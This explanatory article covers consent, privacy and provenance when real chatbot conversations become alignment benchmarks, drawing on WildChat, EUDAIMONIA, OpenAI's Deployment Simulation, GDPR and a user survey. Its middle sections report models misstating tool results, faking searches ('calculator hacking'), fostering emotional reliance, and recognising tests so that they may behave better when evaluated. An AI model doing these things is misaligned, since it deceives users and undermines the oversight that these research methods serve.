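# Consent and provenance when user conversations become alignment benchmarks

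## How does a user's conversation become an alignment benchmark?

An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule. AI companies and researchers use it to measure whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves as intended. They might test, for example, whether the model flatters people or claims to be human. Benchmark builders can invent the inputs or take them from real conversations. Using real conversations raises a question of permission, because people who type into a chatbot usually want an answer and aren't thinking about tests.

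In an invented but ordinary case, Marta, who works in a hospital pharmacy, gets a message from Tom, a colleague on sick leave. He writes that his second round of chemotherapy went badly, that he has not told their manager, and that he doubts he will be back by spring. Marta pastes his message into a chatbot and asks how to answer. The chatbot drafts a sensible four-sentence reply. Marta says it sounds cold, and adds that her sister died of the same cancer, so she finds it hard to write anything. In its second reply, the chatbot calls her a rare friend and invites her to share these feelings with it whenever she likes. She copies part of the draft and sends it to Tom.

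Tom is a third party, someone who is described or quoted in the conversation but took no part in it. He does not know the conversation exists.

### From chat to test item

Marta's chat first has to reach somebody who builds tests. The company that runs the chatbot already holds it as production data, meaning conversations from real use of a released product. Under an opt-in rule, the company may use the chat for other purposes only if Marta actively allows it, such as by joining a programme. Under an opt-out rule, the company may do so unless she forbids it, such as by switching off a setting that she may never have opened. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a user-experience benchmark from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, used opt-in data from users of a Chinese assistant who had enrolled in an "experience program" and authorised the use of their logs for research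 and service improvement. People can also share a single conversation. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on Claude shares the conversation with Anthropic, as a footnote to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains. Or Marta may have used a free chatbot that researchers set up to collect and publish chats, which is how they gathered WildChat, a public dataset that several benchmarks draw on.

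At this point, a collector may have only separate turns rather than whole conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) logged 2,713,695 turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply with the earlier history attached. They joined these into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the text, IP address and browser details. So even a service without user accounts can collect technical data about its users along with their words.

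Most chats are never selected, because test builders want conversations in which a model is likely to fail. The closest real parallel to Marta's case is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or offering themselves as a substitute for human company. The team started from the opening messages of 3.2 million WildChat conversations, 1.4 million of them in English. A small, cheap model picked out casual talk in which ChatGPT's reply broke one of ten rules of conduct, and two stronger models in turn checked its selections. That left 1,047 candidates, or 322 after the team removed duplicates and near-duplicates. A second search found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which, as in Marta's chat, the first reply broke no rules but a later one did. Hong and colleagues instead began with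 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback.

De-identification, which happens before or after the filtering, removes or replaces details that could reveal who a person is. Software scans the text for personally identifying information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and replaces it with placeholders, so "Tom" becomes something like NAME_1. The software doesn't look for details such as the pharmacy, the chemotherapy and the dead sister, so they stay in the text. Hong and colleagues also had a model running on local machines rewrite every query to remove remaining identifying details while keeping what the user wanted.

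Placeholders can also keep a chat from becoming a test. *MemBubble* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its answers, discarded every conversation that contained one, because the missing words can hide what a user prefers. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, also discarded redacted chats. A chat full of names may therefore be excluded for a reason unrelated to anyone's wishes.

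Conversations are selected mostly for whether they make usable tests. *Prosa* started with 3.2 million conversations and filtered them by language, country, length and similarity, which left 2,097. Language models then judged difficulty and clarity, which reduced the number to 1,355, and a random draw reduced it to 1,000. People may also review the conversations. Hong and colleagues had ten annotators, gave every session two independent reviews, and excluded any session that at least one annotator flagged for safety or privacy. In a project like this, at least two strangers would read about Marta's sister if the rewriting had left her in.

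The next step is to decide what counts as a bad reply. Huang and colleagues sent each query to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had a fourth model examine the answers. Every rule that any of the three broke became a "violation check" for that query. Marta's chat might end up with three checks, for flattery, for claiming emotions and for offering to replace human company. The team also had models reword other real queries to provoke more failures while keeping their topic and tone, and 647 of the 969 published queries are such variants. This rewording is easy to confuse with rewriting for privacy, but it isn't meant to remove personal details such as the sister.

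The builder then cuts the chat after Marta's second message and discards the reply that followed. This leaves a conversation prefix, which ends with a user message so that a new model can write the next reply. The prefix and its three checks form a benchmark item, meaning one input with whatever is needed to score the answer. From then on, the wording must stay fixed so that scores from different months are comparable. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 with results for 22 models, and later ran four models released that September on the same items. A careful builder also keeps the item's provenance, the record of where the conversation came from, on what terms, and what was done to it. For Marta's item, this would include the service she used, the consent text she saw, the scan that removed Tom's name, and any rewording since.

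To score a model, the benchmark gives it the prefix, and a judge model grades its reply against each check. The violation rate is the number of checks violated divided by the total number of checks, so a model that flatters Marta but avoids the other two faults adds one to the numerator and three to the denominator. On the 3,147 checks for the opening messages, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate, at 13.8%. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models from six companies and repeated the grading with judges from two companies other than the maker of their main judge. This process sends a message that someone once typed to ChatGPT through the systems of many companies that person had no dealings with.

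The last step is release, which can be partial. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages and their checks without any data about the users. They withheld the 229 longer conversations so that they could test future models on material that had not been public in this form. Hong and colleagues released 1,000 instances, each with a coarse profile of the user, so under their scheme Marta's item would include a short description of her. The profiles list details such as age band, type of region, level of schooling and price class of the device, some of them inferred from the dialogue itself.

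### Four uses of the same chat

Turning a conversation into a benchmark is only one way to use it, and the risks differ a good deal between uses.

The company may monitor its live product. Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing describes a classifier, a small model that scans active conversations on Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with helplines. This can help the person whose chat is being scanned. Monitoring can also produce statistics. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled one million conversations, reduced them to about 639,000 by keeping unique users, and used a classifier to find the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Automated graders analyzed the conversations, and staff checked by hand only a small subset that users had given permission to review. If Marta's conversation were included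 in such a study, it would be counted as part of a percentage.

Companies' internal tests can use the text of the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It automatically removed identifiers first and published only aggregate results. Because the method draws on recent traffic, it need not keep any one chat permanently, as a fixed test set does. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI reports scores on one such set, "Production Benchmarks", whose conversations are representative of hard cases from production data. Anthropic has reused conversations, shared through the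 feedback button, in which people spoke of suicide or self-harm, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, against 36% for the older Opus 4.1. This reuse clearly benefits safety, but it also exposes the people involved, because what they wrote in distress is used repeatedly to test models that did not exist when they wrote it.

Training changes the model, whereas a test leaves it as it was, although the company that runs the model may log the request. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the training text becomes more probable, and a model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training text to other people. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model, WildLlama, directly on WildChat conversations. Conversations can also influence training indirectly. Anthropic studied how people push back when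 they ask for relationship advice, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment, and used those patterns to write synthetic scenarios for training. Marta's complaint that the draft sounded cold could feed into such a pattern without any of her words entering the training data.

Publication exposes users the most, since anyone can copy the text and combine it with other data. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, which are scrambled codes that stay the same for the same address. Zhao and colleagues warned that these might let researchers link one user's conversations, and researchers have since done so. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) grouped the chats by hashed address, removed scripted accounts, and obtained histories for 92,557 users, of whom 16,573 were active enough to study. If Marta had also asked about a rash and a job application over the same connection,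 a reader could find all three conversations together. Published chats can also be reused years later. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four AI companies, two to three years after people had typed them. Outside researchers who want realistic tests depend on public conversations because companies usually cannot share private ones.

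Conversations used to test models can also be used to train them. WildChat reserved 14,743 conversations for a benchmark called WildBench and kept them out of its main release, while the benchmark from Huang and colleagues draws on messages that were already public and that any developer could have trained on. Hong and colleagues state that others should use their data only to evaluate models, not to train them, but nothing in a downloaded file prevents training on it.

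### Four ideas from data-protection law

Under European law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so Tom's illness and Marta's grief both count if somebody could work out who they are. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. At first this is the chatbot company, and later it may be a research team that downloads a copy. A controller needs a lawful basis, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the organisation's aims against the person's rights. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, with some latitude for research. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on reform, according to the Council of the EU's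 *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article that would let organisations develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, which would presumably cover testing. Many providers already rely on that basis for training, but its legality has been in dispute. The member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The reform is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027.

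### What Marta's chat leaves open

Suppose Marta did agree to something, on a consent screen or by leaving a setting alone. Would she have understood from "research" or "service improvement" that annotators might read the chat, or that a rival company's model might answer it three years later? If she agreed to training, did she also agree to testing, and does permission given to the chatbot company or for the first dataset extend to a team that builds a new benchmark from it? Could she give any permission for Tom's message, which he sent only to her? It is also unclear whether removing his name makes permission unnecessary or only makes its absence harder to notice, and who, if anyone, should review the plan before the work starts. If Marta changes her mind after the item has been published, copied and used to score two dozen models, what can she still withdraw?

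## What do real conversations add that invented tests lack?

People who invent test conversations mostly write about failures they already have in mind, so their tests can miss faults nobody has thought of. The tests can show whether a model will help someone build a bomb, but not how often people make such requests in ordinary use. Invented prompts also tend to look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real person. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to measure how far real conversations help with these problems. Their results matter for consent because the case for using a chat like Marta's depends on what testers can learn from it that they couldn't learn from an invented one.

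### How Deployment Simulation works

Most of the evidence comes from Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps. The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent traffic and remove everything that came after each one. If Marta's chat were picked, it could be cut off after her first request or after her remark about her sister. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the live product as the researchers can manage.

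An automated audit searches these simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the team adds any it finds to its list. The team then settles on instructions for a grading model, which counts how often each kind occurs. The team uses that rate as its forecast. If the grader finds hateful content in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the team predicts 20 in every 100,000 after release. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real traffic, and the team compares the two rates.

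The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have answered the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covered 1.3 million conversations. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment in March 2026, and about 200,000 came from each of its three predecessors, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as telling the user that it is working in the background when it isn't. In one of them, "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search.

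### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks include Challenging Prompts, which are production prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The company reports scores on them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the Challenging Prompts about hate, but in production the grader found hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 400 times lower.

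A test with inflated failure rates could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its score stayed at zero and so gave no direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so Deployment Simulation did better only on the large changes. Large changes matter most for a decision to release, though 13 cases are not many.

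These figures show the value of a random sample over a collection of past failures. They do not compare real conversations with invented ones, because both tests use real conversations. A random sample also exposes mostly unremarkable conversations, while a collection of failures gathers those on subjects such as self-harm and sex.

Predicting the rate is harder than predicting its direction. OpenAI measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. The median error it reported across its forecasts was a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to forecasting either 15 or 6.67 when the real rate is 10. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely by category. The table gives a selection, in cases per 100,000 replies.

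| Misbehaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

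The forecast caught a threefold rise in false claims about tools, a warning a company would want before release. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 21 times too low, while repeating the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Repeating the old rate was hard to beat overall. The team had preregistered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change. It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the observed count. For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* failures among *N* replies, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. Deployment Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Its misses on false facts and calculator hacking outweighed its gain on tool results. GPT-5.4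 also behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made "no change" a good forecast for them. Among the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation came closer than the old rate in 8.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved its simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model had already been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the second set could not have been fitted to them. The March forecasts did not beat a forecast of no change either.

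To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap had to come from the test setup, such as tools that behaved differently than in the live product. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Collecting more people's chats would therefore have done little to reduce the error in the calculator hacking forecast.

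There is less evidence that the audit can find unknown faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that their audit would have found it before release. But they ran that check afterwards, and only on this one, fairly common fault.

### Whether models can tell

The clearest advantage over invented tests is that real conversations don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help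 with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked might not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or oversee it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of one set of tests for scheming and 76% of another for cheating on tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

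But real prefixes don't guarantee that a model will take the situation as real. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated its use on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. In these tasks the model acts through tools, and another model makes up the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was still about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, so suspicion expressed in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, which this check would miss.

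### What users' reactions reveal

Real conversations also record what users did next, which can expose a fault that nobody would see from the reply alone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) paraphrases a case in which a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro removed whole rows. It became clear that ChatGPT should have asked first only when the user came back, surprised and annoyed at having lost all their data.

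Sheahan uses reasoning models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and then to assess whether something ChatGPT did may have caused it. Other models group the findings into common themes. Nobody has to specify the faults in advance. Conversations with falling sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users seemed not to have noticed some of these faults.

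Sheahan gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so it is hard to know how many chats with upset users the method must search to find one real fault. Mood is also an imperfect guide to faults. A search for falling sentiment would probably flag Marta's complaint that the first draft sounded cold, but she did not complain about the more worrying reply, in which the chatbot called her a rare friend and invited her to keep confiding in it. The search would have to find that reply through her complaint about the draft.

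Deployment Simulation discards everything after the chosen message, including the user's reaction to the old reply, while Sheahan's judges depend on that reaction. Sheahan's approach also finds conversations in which people are frustrated or distressed, and some of these can end up in a fixed test. To measure how well different models judged, Sheahan built an evaluation set from production chats and staged attempts to provoke misbehaviour, with severity ratings from human experts for comparison. GPT-5 did better on it than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than the still older o1.

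### Can public chats replace private logs?

Outside researchers must rely on public chats such as those in WildChat, whose users agreed to publication. These chats date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly short. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could substitute for private traffic. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and graded the replies in 19 categories. They compared the results with the rates they had measured in each model's real traffic.

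Estimates based on WildChat were more accurate than the dataset's age would suggest. They were typically within a factor of three of the real rate, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. These margins are wide, but the real rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000 between categories, so the estimates could still separate common failures from rare ones. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the old conversations contained no examples of it. In a direct comparison on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. WildChat was weaker at the simpler task of predicting which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

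WildChat does much worse on agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a long task. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to such work, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, and report errors about 37 times larger in these than in the rest. They must have calculated that ratio differently from their averages, since they put the mean error for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, at only 3.6-fold. It is therefore safer to treat the ratio as evidence of a large gap than as a measure of its size. The cause of the gap is clear enough, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

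Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies rarely show them a model's raw reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Consented public data can replace private logs for some purposes. Outsiders can use it to learn roughly which ordinary chat failures are common and to test models from different companies on the same conversations. They can't yet use it to estimate failure rates precisely or to learn much about agents. Researchers know how far to trust WildChat only because OpenAI checked it against private logs, and that check covered only OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may be a better test of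 that company's newer models than of other companies' models.

Testers may not need anyone's private conversations to find out which of two models behaves better overall. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies on WildChat prompts, then compared the result with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary chats may pick up a general quality that also governs behaviour in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, which may explain part of the agreement. The stronger argument for using real conversations is to measure how often particular things go wrong.

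### Who is missing from the sample

Testers' ability to detect rare failures depends first on how many conversations they have. Suppose a model fails in 0.003% of conversations, or 3 in every 100,000. The chance that any one conversation is free of the failure is 0.99997, so the chance that all 100,000 are free of it is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%. With a sample of that size, testers therefore have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

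One case may not be enough to recognise a new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect one only if it appeared at least ten times, so they needed about 700,000 conversations to be confident of catching new faults at roughly the same 0.003% rate. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For faults that rare, testers still have to invent situations that provoke them.

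These calculations assume that the sampled conversations resemble the rest, but users who consent to sampling may differ from those who refuse. In a made-up example, 80% of a chatbot's users let the company test with their chats, and the model fails in 2 of every 10,000 of those chats. The other 20% refuse, perhaps because they discuss more delicate things, and the model fails in 6 of every 10,000 of theirs. If users in both groups chat equally often, the true failure rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 per 10,000. The company can sample only the first group, so it measures 2 and underestimates the failure rate by more than a quarter.

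A larger sample does not reduce the error, which equals the share of users who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates, here 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8 per 10,000. More data can even make the wrong answer look certain. With 100,000 permitted chats, the company would expect about 20 failures, and the usual 95% margin for chance would run from roughly 1.1 to 2.9 per 10,000, which just includes the true rate. With 10 million chats, the margin would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.1, and the company would wrongly rule out the true rate.

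The fewer people take part, the larger the possible error. If only 5% of users allowed testing and the two failure rates stayed the same, the company would still measure 2, but the true rate would be 5.8. If few users change the default, an opt-in rule is therefore more exposed to this bias than an opt-out rule, whatever the ethical merits of each.

Nobody has published the size of this gap for ChatGPT, and it could run in either direction. Sheahan and Carroll expected that the chats people volunteered for WildChat might underrepresent sensitive uses. But people might also refuse because they work with confidential spreadsheets, on which the model could fail less often. The last step of Deployment Simulation, checking the forecast after release, would not reveal the gap, because OpenAI takes both the forecast and the rate it measures after release from users who allow the use of their data.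 In the invented example, the company would forecast 2, measure 2, and conclude that its method worked.

This bias affects comparisons between models less. If a new model halves the failures in both groups, the measured rate falls from 2 to 1 and the true rate from 2.8 to 1.4, so the company correctly sees an improvement. The comparison would mislead only if the new model affected the two groups differently, for example by getting better at homework and worse at conversations about illness. If the company knew which topics or languages were more common among the people who refused, it could correct part of the bias by giving similar chats more weight. But to find that out, it would have to analyse conversations that people had told it not to use.

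## What do users consider acceptable, and what makes their consent valid?

A company that samples chats only from users who allow it assumes that those users made a choice. In research ethics, such a choice usually counts as valid consent only if people have the relevant information, understand it, agree without pressure, know what purpose they are agreeing to, and can refuse. Much of this appears in the Common Rule, the US policy for federally conducted or supported research on people. Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)* reproduces an older wording of the rule, which requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to consider taking part, minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence, and use understandable language. Under the GDPR, consent must likewise be free, specific, informed and unambiguous.

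An agreement can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose Marta accepted terms that let the company use chats to improve its services. She had the information, but she may not have understood that improving a service can include strangers reading about her sister. If her hospital required staff to use this chatbot, she could hardly have refused. She also agreed when she opened her account, before she knew what she would type.

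The timing of consent matters more when the chatbot works well. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 US users who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it cared about them, but participants reported that its detailed understanding and useful answers led them to disclose more sensitive things. Someone who agrees at sign-up is therefore agreeing to the use of things they may not expect to share.

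### One study, future research or general terms

The most specific kind of consent covers a single study. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear while people use chatbots, the researchers told applicants that a tool would collect and send back the text of their conversations. They also said they would anonymise the conversations and might share them with researchers or print snippets in publications. If Marta had joined this study, she would have known about the collection before she pasted in Tom's message and could have left it out.

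Even consent to one study often allows some reuse. The consent page in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from people, said that other researchers might receive participants' anonymised answers for further study of the same topic. It also said that participants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

Broad consent covers research that nobody has designed yet. The 2018 version of the Common Rule added it because the details of future research are hard to predict, and a review board might find that an old consent form did not adequately describe a new study (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Researchers then had to obtain new consent or ask the board to waive it. *General requirements for informed consent* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) allows broad consent to replace the ordinary kind only for storing, maintaining and reusing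 identifiable private information or biological samples. Researchers must describe the types of research that may follow, and they can't omit any of the required elements. A broad consent form for chats might state that researchers may publish the conversations and use them to test how AI models behave, including other companies' models. Marta could then agree to a benchmark that did not yet exist and still have a fair idea of what she was agreeing to.

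Accepting general terms requires much less of the user. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) describes the usual "clickwrap" agreement, which users accept with a single click on a button marked "I agree". It typically protects the company, and many people accept it without knowing what it contains. The paper cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that a person would need about 76 working days to read every privacy policy they encounter in a year. A click may well be enough for a contract, but it is weak evidence that Marta understood anything about benchmarks, and a default setting she never changed is even weaker evidence. One proposed remedy is dynamic consent, which began in biomedical research. People choose which data they share and for what purposes, see how researchers use it, and can change their minds later.

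### Contextual integrity

When consent is needed is a separate question from what makes it valid. Doctors routinely share patient information with colleagues without a new consent form, and few patients object. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why some transfers seem fine and others don't. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, such as medicine, friendship or education, so sharing information is not a harm in itself.

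To compare a flow with those norms, an analyst must specify five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. In Marta's case, the parameters might look like this.

| Parameter | When Marta asks for help | When her chat becomes a public benchmark item |
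|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta, her sister and Tom | The same people |
| Sender | Marta | The chatbot company or a dataset builder |
| Recipient | The company, through its chatbot | Annotators, other companies, anyone who downloads the file |
| Information type | An illness, a bereavement, a draft letter | The same text without names, with labels for likely failures |
| Transmission principle | To get a reply | Whatever terms she accepted |

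Consent is one transmission principle among many. Information can also be shared in confidence, because the law requires it, in exchange for something, or on condition that both sides can see each other. Nissenbaum criticises "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies, because it makes any practice acceptable as long as the company notifies people and lets them refuse. She points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. People were angry that the consultancy had bypassed consent, and also that such a firm had the data at all.

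Purpose is not one of the five parameters, which makes them hard to apply to testing. If a company answers Marta and later replays her chat in a test on its own servers, the use of the text changes but its recipient does not. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) instead counts purpose as part of the transmission principle, so on that view a change of use creates a new flow.

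Chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Cheon and colleagues, who write about companies that report users to the police, start from the rule that a company may use a conversation only to reply to it and must justify any other use. They accept safety checks against abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of the checks. They present this rule as a moral choice and do not claim that it describes what users expect.

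### What 300 ChatGPT users thought

The most direct evidence on users' expectations comes from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each respondent saw 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether anyone had asked or informed the respondent, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained personally identifying information. The eight purposes included personalising advertising, training future AI models, creating a public dataset for AI research and studying the risks of AI to society.

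Respondents separately rated, on a 100-point scale, how appropriate each scenario's use of their data was and how much it would concern them. Across 9,000 ratings of each kind, the mean was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

Tran and colleagues used a linear mixed model to estimate separately how many points each of the seven details adds or subtracts, allowing for some people giving higher ratings than others throughout. In their reference scenario, a US hospital receives all of someone's conversations to improve users' experience with AI. The person has been asked for consent in advance, and the conversations have been anonymised and personal details removed. The model's estimated appropriateness rating for this scenario is 41.4 points. The table shows how selected changes to the scenario alter the two ratings, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

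| Change from the reference scenario | Effect on appropriateness | 95% range | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informs the person | −4.15 | −5.6 to −2.7 | +2.42 |
| Someone informs the person but does not ask | −0.37 | −1.8 to 1.0 | +0.23 |
| Personal details stay in | −2.03 | −3.2 to −0.9 | +2.33 |
| Conversations are not anonymous | −1.36 | −2.5 to −0.2 | +1.12 |
| Purpose: studying AI risks | +0.41 | −1.7 to 2.5 | +0.02 |
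| Purpose: a public research dataset | +0.13 | −1.9 to 2.2 | +0.39 |
| Purpose: personalised advertising | −0.71 | −3.0 to 1.6 | +0.08 |

Collecting the data without telling people had the largest effect on acceptability, followed by leaving personal details in. Using the data to study AI risks or to create a public research dataset made no detectable difference, nor did the recipient, the location or the type of conversation. At first sight, then, users don't find a benchmark more acceptable when it is for safety work.

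Tran and colleagues conclude that respondents cared most about being asked in advance and having personal information removed. Their data support the claim about personal information better than the claim about being asked. Respondents rated being informed almost the same as being asked, so they clearly objected only to secret collection. The wording of the vignettes may have contributed to the similar ratings, because they said only that someone had asked for consent, not that the respondent had given it.

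### How far to trust the result

Without any of the three safeguards, the estimated average rating falls from 41.4 to 33.8 (41.38 − 4.15 − 2.03 − 1.36). This drop of about 7.5 points is small, roughly a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of 31.3. Even with all three safeguards in place, the average is below the neutral point of 50, so asking permission and removing names made these scenarios less objectionable to the average respondent, but not acceptable.

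Hurried reading may explain part of this. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made participants spend at least five seconds on each vignette. The survey took notably longer, which suggests that many people had been spending less. The team then dropped the requirement but discarded the fastest responses to the final survey. People who skim 30 nearly identical paragraphs will miss some details, which pulls the estimated effect of every detail towards zero.

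The survey doesn't show that purpose is irrelevant. The range for studying AI risks includes a gain of more than two points, about as large as the loss from leaving personal details in. Tran and colleagues think their cautious analysis is more likely to have missed real effects than found false ones. No vignette described testing a model before release, and the comparison purpose, improving users' experience with AI, is already close to that.

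Other answers in the same survey suggest that people do care what their chats are used for. On a scale where 50 is neutral, respondents averaged 62.9 for willingness to give a chatbot access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised replies. Willingness fell to 47.7 for improving search results and 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular, a gap of 36 points between the highest and lowest scores. These questions measured willingness rather than appropriateness and were not part of the preregistered plan, so the scores are not directly comparable with the vignette ratings.

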